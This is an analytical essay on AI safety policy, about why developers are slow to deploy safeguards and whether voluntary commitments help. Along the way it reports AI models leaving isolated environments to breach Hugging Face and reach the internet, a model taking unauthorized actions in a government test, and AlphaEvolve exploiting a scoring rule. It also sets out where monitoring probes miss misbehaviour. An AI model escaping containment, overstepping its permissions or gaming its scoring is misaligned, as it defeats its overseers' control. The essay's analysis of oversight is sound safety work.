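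OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still studying whether probes recognize unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample is more likely to include common failures than rare ones. A problem that the probes miss has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the reviewer if it appears in one transcript and about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) if it appears in 20, assuming that OpenAI samples each transcript independently.

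OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent check of this result. The engineers also knew the details of the incident when they improved the monitors, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

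A real case in September is stronger evidence. According to The Tribune, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The monitoring worked as intended, but the barriers it was meant to back up had failed again.

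### Whether a promise would have closed the gap

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which triggered a requirement to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. OpenAI made the decision within days, but moving the workloads took much longer. The company wrote the detailed monitoring requirements only after the incident and described them as extending beyond the framework.

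An earlier promise to monitor every tool-using workload would probably have shortened the delay, because OpenAI was already using the method on coding agents. Engineers could have connected research workloads one by one before July, without an emergency pause. Before the incident, coverage was incomplete because of the company's priorities. Integration became the main cause of delay only after the company decided to cover everything.

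The promise would have needed precise wording, however, because a company could truthfully claim to "monitor its frontier models" while monitoring only its coding agents. A gap like OpenAI's would be visible if the commitment listed each route, including training runs and internal tests, and required the company to report the share it monitors. The list would need regular revision, since engineers keep adding products and kinds of test.

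### Failures that appear late

An advance commitment can pay for interfaces, test data and staff. In the Gemini study, Google DeepMind learned that its probes failed on long inputs without needing an attack by a real customer. The researchers made long inputs by surrounding short requests with publicly available code. A company that had promised to deploy probes could have paid for the same test set a year earlier, and its engineers would have found the problem as soon as they had a probe to try.

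Test data loses value as models improve. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. It also found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable for predicting how often a safeguard would be needed.

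Other failures appear only when engineers put the finished parts together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because components that work correctly alone can create new weaknesses when combined. A company can plan a combined test in advance, but it can't run the test until the last component is ready.

Automation may shorten this late work more than an advance commitment would. AlphaEvolve came up with its probe design itself, and the researchers also used it to improve their simulated attacks, raising the success rate from 20 to 26 per cent. But it needed a lot of supervision. The scoring counted a missing answer as a success, so in some early runs AlphaEvolve wrote attacks so long that they crashed the servers, and the researchers had to correct the scoring and try again.

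Time with the finished model is also getting scarcer. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers say that developers now give them days before a release instead of weeks, and that shared, limited access prevents them from running large tests. A developer could promise its engineers and outside testers a minimum period with the final model and all its safeguards running. This wouldn't shorten integration, but it would give them a better chance of finding a failure before users do.

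## Organizational attention

A safeguard can go unused even when it is affordable, tested and simple to install. Sometimes nobody with authority over staff and computing has made it a priority. Sometimes the team that wants to deploy it needs help from other teams whose managers have set them different goals.

### Attention, skill and money

A company lacks attention if it has the people and chips to do the work but is using them for something else. It lacks skill if none of its staff can do the work, and money if it can't afford to hire people or buy chips. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether an executive could end the delay by reassigning existing employees. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in 2026. They already worked there, so at least some of the security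 work had needed a decision rather than new hires.

A lack of resources is harder to distinguish from a lack of organizational attention from inside a safety team. A team that can't get chips sees a shortage of resources, even if the company has thousands of them. But if the company had the chips and gave them to another team, the delay was caused by a lack of attention.

Attention is hardest to secure when a safeguard depends on many teams, as Anthropic's classifiers did with their six integration tasks. Suppose a safeguard needs six teams, and each has an 80 per cent chance of treating it as urgent. If they decide independently, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so the safeguard will probably be late even though most managers support it. If a commitment raises each team's chance to 95 per cent, the chance for all six rises to about 74 per cent.

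### Testimony from inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence that a commitment can secure attention comes from Karnofsky's account of what the earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy achieved, which he published when the company released the third version in February 2026. Karnofsky wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025.

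Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without something very like the policy, at least for the particular dangerous uses that the company's strongest classifiers cover. He writes that researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

He attributes much of the effect to common knowledge. Employees knew that resisting jailbreaks was a public goal with the leadership's support, and they knew that colleagues in other departments knew it too. This matters when an engineer needs help from a busy team that has its own view of which risks are serious. The engineer can point to a goal the company has already adopted, without first having to convince the team that jailbreaks are important.

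The policy also gave one person, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of tracking the goal across departments. The officer took part in many of the decisions that could affect the goal and met regularly with people from different parts of the company. Karnofsky reported to the officer and advised teams on what they had to do to meet the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards also affected internal discussions after launch. When staff considered exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers worked, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky thought this discouraged, but did not forbid, changes that increased risk.

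He calls the jailbreak work a partial success and says he feels "pretty uncertain" that it deserved all the energy it received. The classifiers are meant to stop novices from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, a risk he doesn't consider among the most extreme from AI. He also asks whether strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many.

The effect didn't carry over to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, which people at Anthropic generally understood to require protection against attackers backed by governments. Karnofsky found that work towards ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work because the new goals were "daunting and abstract". Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon. He concluded that a commitment concentrates effort best when its target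 is ambitious but achievable.

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea behind these policies, worked on Anthropic's as his main job and led its revision, so he has reasons to think that it accomplished something. He also has a reason to play down the policy's implied promise to delay development and deployment until safeguards are ready. The third version drops that promise, and the revision is easier to defend if the promise had done little. Karnofsky writes that most of the policy's force came from the public goal and the leadership's support for it, and that under the new version embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews will still push people to act. When Anthropic announced the third version, it put more weight on the role of model launches. It had hoped the policy would compel it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching and training models, and it said that this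 made their importance clear to a growing organization.

Evidence from before the revision supports part of his account. Sharma and colleagues had already linked their classifiers to the policy in early 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and it did not cite an incident as its reason.

Other developers took similar steps that year, which makes the policy's contribution harder to isolate. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards after tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. All three had safety frameworks, which may have prompted them to act, but the test results alone might have persuaded any careful company. Karnofsky explains in his testimony how the policy worked inside Anthropic, but he does not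 estimate how many months it saved.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI never kept this promise, according to about six people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team received far less than 20 per cent through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused. It still published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of computing power held back the team's more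 ambitious ideas.

The same source said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The source gave several possible readings, which imply very different amounts of computing. The table shows each amount as a percentage of what OpenAI's July 2023 capacity could provide in one year.

| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year | Due by the end of the third year | Total after four years |
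|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1–2% | 3–6% | 20% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 per cent in its first year and still been on schedule. A manager who wanted the chips for something else could therefore refuse the team's request and say, truthfully or not, that the rest would come later. The promise also covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's capacity had then quadrupled, a fifth of the old total would have been a twentieth of the new one.

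Kahn's sources also said the team lost influence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the team with Jan Leike, voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. According to the sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over computing power. Five said the problems grew worse after he left. Another said the team had struggled to get computing power from the beginning, so his departure can't explain all of the problems.

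The sources spoke anonymously, and some of the team's members had reason to resent the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But when Leike resigned, he complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' main claim.

Other teams wanted the same chips, so managers may have refused a request without being indifferent to safety. But a commitment is meant to settle that competition in advance, and this one evidently didn't. The pledge covered research and didn't require OpenAI to deploy any validated method, so it is evidence about whether a promise secures attention inside a company, and only indirectly about deployment lag.

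### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In July 2023, the US government obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, and empowering the trust and safety teams that deal with misuse of a company's products.

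In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole group discussed the rest.

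The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. The paper gives an average of 17 per cent for this commitment in one place and 23 in another, apparently because Palantir is listed as meeting none of the three indicators in the text but all of them in the table of scores.

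One indicator that bears directly on attention required a company to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources, authority or both. Only Google and Inflection met it. They had made their teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process for models and allowed the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Inflection met only 37 per cent of the indicators overall, so a company's total score is a poor guide to how much power its safety staff have.

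By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know. All 16 had also joined a government consortium, which counted as a suitable forum for sharing information. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or commercially useful, as one would expect if the promises had little effect on their priorities.

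The main objection to the study, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it and still score zero on them. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A score can therefore leave out much of what a company does. Anthropic, for example, received no point for empowering its safety team, although Karnofsky describes an officer there with a part in decisions across the company. The comparison is inexact, because some of that officer's work came after the study's cut-off date and the indicator concerned a different kind of team.

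The method can also make companies look better than they are. Several satisfied the indicators on marking AI-generated sound and images because they didn't make models that produce them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined that step. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

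The researchers also didn't score the companies before they signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent, but the members may already have taken safety more seriously, or had more staff to write about it, before the White House approached them. The study shows that many companies published little evidence of keeping their promises, but it can't show that the promises had no effect.

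### Why one commitment secured attention

Anthropic's jailbreak goal differed from the other commitments in several ways at once.

| Feature | Anthropic's ASL-3 jailbreak goal | OpenAI's computing pledge | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | An officer involved in decisions across departments | Team leaders who had to ask others for chips | Left to each company |
| Launch depends on it | Yes, for models that need ASL-3 | No | Only a general duty to make products safe before release |
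| Date | None; a capability was the trigger | Four years, with no known interim targets | Immediate start, no deadlines |
| Public report | Yes, on the safeguards as a whole | No agreed measure to report against | Required on models, but not on whether companies kept the commitments |

The case for a named owner has the most support. People at Anthropic and OpenAI independently described one senior person's influence as important, in one case because the person was present and in the other because he had left. A title alone isn't enough, since the Superalignment team had a named leader until the end. The owner needs either control of staff and computing resources or regular access to the people who control them. This evidence is only suggestive because it is testimony from two companies.

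The effect of a blocked launch is harder to judge. If a company can't sell a model without a safeguard, its product managers have their own reason to help finish the safeguard. Anthropic's official account supports this explanation, but Karnofsky thinks the public goal mattered more and says that staff never sacrificed everything else to meet the requirements.

The third version of Anthropic's policy offers a partial test of whether the threat of a delayed launch was essential to the speed of the ASL-3 work. It requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress towards them. Before adopting each goal, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it achievable. If work on these goals moves as quickly as the ASL-3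 work did, the threat probably wasn't essential. Slower progress would be harder to interpret, because the goals differ from those of the ASL-3 work.

The ASL-3 case clearly didn't need a calendar date, because the policy named a capability instead. OpenAI's four-year period did not help the Superalignment team in its first year. Interim dates might have helped by giving the team a missed target to complain about, but that is conjecture.

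Karnofsky recalls colleagues who didn't want to explain a weaker safeguard, which is some evidence that public reports help keep a safeguard in place after a company has deployed it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, for instance six months after making it. This is sensible, but it hasn't been tested as a way to speed up the first deployment.

Karnofsky's explanation, that a target should be ambitious but achievable, fits the difference between ASL-3 and ASL-4. It fits OpenAI less well. The target was achievable, because the company had already secured the computing it promised, but the team still didn't receive that computing.

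Another possibility is that commitments work mainly in companies where influential people already care about the risk. Karnofsky accepts much of this, writing that most of the effect of such policies depends on some people taking them seriously, and that a company that adopts one to look good will probably drop it when it becomes burdensome. On this view, a commitment helps concerned employees coordinate but can't replace them.

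Developers can also apply the same ideas to a much smaller task. When OpenAI's new monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule sets in advance who must respond, how long they have and what happens if they remain unsure, so nobody has to find a manager willing to act during an emergency.

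### The reassignments of 2026

Both companies moved many staff or a large amount of computing power to safety and security during 2026. If earlier commitments caused these moves, the dates should show that priorities changed before any incident made the moves urgent.

Anthropic began transferring about 150 product engineers to security in April, according to Nolan. The company paused some training after two incidents that it reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Those reports can't explain the transfer, which started three months earlier. Anthropic had published its first roadmap, which included security goals, in February, so a commitment may have contributed. Equally, Anthropic may have published the roadmap and moved the engineers because models were becoming better at hacking. Neither Nolan's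 article nor Anthropic's announcement of the roadmap links the transfer to the roadmap.

Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards when it announced more moves at the end of November. Mathur reports that these involved more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

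Amodei said that no safety or security incident was behind the delay to pretraining, which he announced at the same time as these later transfers. His statement was about only the delay, not the transfers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him attributing the delay to a recent decision to require better alignment and security before training the next models. He was describing a new standard rather than an existing trigger taking effect.

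Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards principles he wants governments to turn into law, and says the company hopes to formalize them over time. Anthropic therefore acted before making a firmer commitment. More than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses.

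In August 2026 Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems. He gave no figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. At the monitoring's overhead of about 20 per cent, checking a tenth of the total would need an extra 2 per cent of the total, and checking half would need an extra 10 per cent. Neither figure can be compared with the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023, which was a share of its whole capacity at the time and was meant for research.

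The incident at Hugging Face was most likely the main cause of OpenAI's change. OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards and alignment requirements from that event. The requirement that Astra triggered under the Preparedness Framework also played some part, but the framework had existed for years without leading OpenAI to monitor most research runs in the same way.

Incidents can redirect a company faster than most promises do, but only after a failure, and they draw attention to that failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The ASL-3 classifiers remain the better example of a commitment directing attention to a danger before an incident did.

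### Whether attention only moves

Karnofsky shares the worry that a commitment to one safeguard takes people away from other safety work. He writes that safety-minded employees often do the work these policies create, and may have to leave more important projects to do it. He suspects, for example, that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security.

How much engineering time a commitment to one safeguard takes from another depends on what the engineers would have done otherwise. In a hypothetical company, 12 safety engineers have to build safeguards A and B, each of which takes 24 months of one person's work.

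| How the company assigns engineers | A finished | B finished |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, half work on each | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| No commitment, everyone starts with B | Month 4 | Month 2 |
| Commitment to A, everyone starts with A | Month 2 | Month 4 |
| Commitment to A, and 12 product engineers join | Month 1 | Month 2 |

If the engineers would otherwise have split their time evenly between A and B, the commitment brings A forward by two months without delaying B, because they finish A before starting B instead of building both safeguards over the full four months. If they would otherwise have started with B, the commitment only reverses the order, and the company gains only if A matters more.

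The example overstates the benefits of commitments in some ways. Doubling the staff on a large project usually makes it less efficient, and a classifier needs staff to maintain it after launch, which leaves fewer for B. There may also be a third and a fourth safeguard that nobody has promised. Each new commitment to something else would delay these further, and no public goal would show that they were late.

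In the last row, the extra engineers come from outside safety, so both safeguards arrive sooner and products are delayed instead. Anthropic's transfers in 2026 resemble this case, because most of the people came from product work or from teams that build and run more capable models. The objection is therefore weaker for those transfers, but not for the earlier ASL-3 work, which drew on people who already worked on safety. Even so, more than 100 people new to alignment, monitoring or security need experienced colleagues to train them and check their work, which leaves those colleagues less time for their existing projects.

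## Competitive pressure

A company can have a finished safeguard and engineers ready to deploy it, but still hold it back because its rivals don't use it. An advance commitment seems least able to help with this delay, since it binds only the company that makes it.

### The argument against promising alone

The argument has three premises: using the safeguard delays the developer or reduces its revenue, rivals don't face the same losses, and the developer can easily revise its promise. If all three hold, the developer will keep the promise while the losses are small and drop it once they become large, which is when people were relying on it. This is a form of time inconsistency in which the pressure to change the plan comes from other companies.

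In an invented example, two developers, A and B, each expect a profit of 10 from a new model. Using the safeguard costs 2. If only one developer uses it, that developer loses customers worth 3 in profit to the other. Each model released without the safeguard also costs A and B an expected 2 each, because an accident would lead to stricter rules for the whole industry and less trust in it.

| | B uses the safeguard | B skips it |
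|---|---|---|
| **A uses the safeguard** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| **A skips it** | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by skipping the safeguard, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn 6 each, although each would earn 8 if both used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only A promises to use the safeguard, B still does best by skipping it. A then earns 3 instead of 6 and has a reason to withdraw the promise.

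A developer's gain from skipping the safeguard is

*c* + *m* − *r*

where *c* is the cost of using it, *m* is the profit that moves to a developer that skips it, and *r* is the reduction in the developer's own expected losses from accidents. In the table this is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. The argument fails if the total is negative. That could happen if customers preferred the protected product, which would make *m* negative, or if a recent accident convinced managers that *r* was larger than they had thought.

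### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose each developer promises to use the safeguard only if the other does. If both keep their word, they earn 8 each. If B refuses to sign, A is free of its promise and earns 6, as it would have anyway. A conditional promise therefore protects A from the worst outcome in the table.

Either developer could still sign the commitment and then not use the safeguard. If the payoffs are monthly, a developer that cheats this way gets 3 extra each month until the other notices and stops using the safeguard too. After that, the cheat gets 6 a month instead of the 8 it would get if both complied. If B takes two months to notice, A gains 6 and then loses 2 a month, so A comes out ahead only if the competition ends within three months of the discovery. If B takes six months, A gains 18 and comes out ahead only if the competition ends within nine months of the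 discovery.

Conditional promises work best when developers can check on each other quickly and expect to compete for a long time. Both conditions are doubtful in AI. Outsiders cannot easily see what monitoring a company does internally, and a developer that expects one model to settle the race has little to fear from later retaliation. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment about the pace of development.

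A fine can replace retaliation. A developer has no reason to break its promise if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than the 3 it would gain. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to be more than 6. But if the fine applies only to companies that made a promise, and B made none, A gets 3 while B gets 11, so A would do better not to promise. Enforcement solves the problem only if it also covers B.

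### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar problem for a whole population of developers. In its model, developers race in pairs to complete a fixed number of steps and win a prize. A safe developer advances one step per round. An unsafe one advances *s* steps (*s* > 1), but has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything. Two developers of the same type share the prize. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

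Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing early is valuable in itself. If the prize is so large that other costs and revenues do not matter, and a safe developer winning alone would earn 1 per round, the payoffs are as follows.

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Developers as a group do better if all of them are safe when 1/2 is more than *s*(1 − *p*)/2, or

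*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But safe behaviour tends to spread without outside help only if it earns more against an even mix of rivals. That requires 1/2 + 0 to be more than *s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*)/2, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely, but unsafe behaviour still prevails. Below 33 per cent, the developers gain more from speed than they lose in disasters, so a regulator that punished all risk-taking would leave them worse off.

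Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to join an agreement to act safely. Only those that join and then break it face a penalty, either from the other developer or an institution. In the short races they studied, this arrangement encouraged safety where it was beneficial, without discouraging fast development where the risk was low.

Developers join voluntarily, but the result depends on somebody detecting and punishing those who cheat, so it does not support relying on promises that a company can break or rewrite freely. In the model, a disaster also ruins only the developer that caused it. A real accident could harm millions of people who have no stake in the race, which would make safety worthwhile at a much lower probability than 33 per cent.

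### Text watermarking and the reactions of users

Text watermarking is a good test of whether competitive pressure comes only from the technical burden of a safeguard, because it needs no retraining and very little computing. A language model usually has several suitable choices for the next token and picks one partly at random. A watermarking system uses a secret key to favour some of these choices in a pattern that readers don't notice. Anyone with the key can measure how closely a text follows the pattern and estimate whether the model wrote it.

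The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 promised to develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to recognize AI-generated content. The detailed wording covered sound and images but not text, so a company could keep the promise without marking chatbot text.

Seetharaman and Barnum (2024), in the Wall Street Journal's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It.*, reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year but had not been released. According to company documents, it was 99.9 per cent accurate when the text was long enough. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30 per cent said they would use the product less if OpenAI added watermarks and a rival didn't.

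In the formula, *c* was close to zero but *m* looked large. The survey measured what people said they would do, and some of them might have stayed. Competition was only part of the reason for the delay, because OpenAI also had objections unrelated to rivals. People could remove the watermark by passing the text through another model, and the company worried that detection might stigmatize people who use AI because English isn't their first language.

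Google did deploy a similar method, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. In a test on nearly 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

Google's result and OpenAI's survey could both be right because they measured different things. Google tested whether the watermark made answers worse, while OpenAI asked people how they would react to a product that marked its text. A student who wants to pass off an essay as their own cares about detection, however good the essay is. Detecting Google's watermark also requires Google's key, so a teacher couldn't simply check homework for it. Google may have avoided much of the commercial cost because few people outside the company could use the watermark against its customers.

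European law now reduces the advantage of a rival that doesn't mark its AI-generated text. The EU's AI Act requires all providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video to add machine-readable marks that make the output's origin detectable. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, with a short transition period for systems already on the market. It doesn't prescribe watermarks, and it applies only as far as marking is technically feasible, which leaves developers some room to argue that marking text isn't.

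### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known test of whether a developer can revise a promise with little consequence to itself. The company had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. It removed that language on 24 February 2026.

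*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that under the new policy Anthropic still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. They include RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights from theft by governments. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones, but now it starts with weaker requirements and will add stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

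Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic might not be able to meet the higher requirements alone. RAND says that meeting its next security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

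The main argument, according to Williams and Freund, was that if Anthropic slowed down while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's later delay illustrates this reasoning with numbers. If a careful company thinks a good outcome is 80 per cent likely with itself in front but 60 per cent likely with a rival in front, it makes things worse by stopping alone.

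The calculation depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals, which every developer may believe, and that stopping wouldn't persuade others to slow down. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signalled danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company continued anyway. Karnofsky thinks a pause based on ambiguous evidence would more likely look like a false alarm.

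Critics objected most strongly to how Anthropic had presented the earlier promise. One recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, because the pause then depends on whether its leaders still think it wise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major revisions and that a voluntary pause without regulation had never been a core aim of such policies. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund also fault the company for failing to correct that impression. However, they had already thought it unlikely to pause, and they came to prefer the revision to a promise it wouldn't keep.

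The revision doesn't appear to have cost Anthropic much money. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Nobody can know whether it would have raised more under the old policy. The revision most clearly damaged trust among people who follow AI safety, some of whom Anthropic hopes to recruit.

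The case supports the premise that companies can easily revise their promises, with one qualification. Anthropic had already met the ASL-3 standard, at a cost it called reasonable, and it kept those protections. It withdrew the part of the promise that could have forced it out of the race, before reaching the capability levels at which that part would have applied. A promise can therefore speed up a moderately burdensome safeguard, even if the company would abandon the promise once keeping it became much more burdensome.

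### Escape clauses

Anthropic's promise had always included an escape clause, a provision that releases a developer from a commitment, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly malicious developer was moving so recklessly towards catastrophe that Anthropic needed its own AI to stop it. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

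Other developers' frameworks contain similar provisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. Under it, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

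An escape clause protects a developer from the worst payoff in the table, so it makes a company more willing to promise something demanding. But the developer decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, even though it often can't see them and benefits from concluding that they are weak. If several developers have such clauses, one careless company can release all of them from their commitments. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change helps, since outsiders could at least dispute the reasons.

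The wording of the trigger also matters. OpenAI's clause depends on a release, which everyone can observe. Anthropic's second version could apply when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold, which would have let the company act sooner but is much harder to establish. Anthropic eventually rewrote its policy instead of using the clause. Williams and Freund think that relying on the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little to the risk, even if that wasn't true.

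In the third version, Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is comparable. If every developer adopted this rule, one company's improvement would spread to the others. But the rule doesn't require any developer to improve first, so they could all follow it without improving.

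### Whether rivals follow

The argument against making a commitment unilaterally assumes that rivals won't follow, leaving the developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic has long hoped that they would follow, and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. Some companies also introduced classifiers similar to Anthropic's for content related to biological weapons. But these companies were watching the same capability tests and dealing with the same governments, so they might have done this without Anthropic's example.

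Amodei describes one way the influence could work. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, this would reduce *m* or even make it negative, because a developer that skipped a safeguard would lose employees.

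Amodei is judging the success of his own strategy here, and he gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, giving other companies a false idea of how much it matters for recruitment. He also objects that a company has to compete at the frontier to have this kind of influence, which encourages others to race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension, saying that the leading company has the most influence but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

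Recruitment can affect only practices that candidates hear about and value. Candidates are more likely to know and care about a public commitment to outside evaluators than the error rate of an internal monitor. Recruitment is also likely to have little effect on any safeguard that takes computing power away from the researchers a company is trying to hire.

### Delays that no threshold required

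Both leading developers delayed work in the second half of 2026, although rivals could have gained from the delays. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and came shortly after OpenAI had decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached a Critical threshold. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) links Anthropic's September pause to a model's unauthorized internet access.

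OpenAI has since said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company added that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It therefore paused despite being in the position of developer A in the table.

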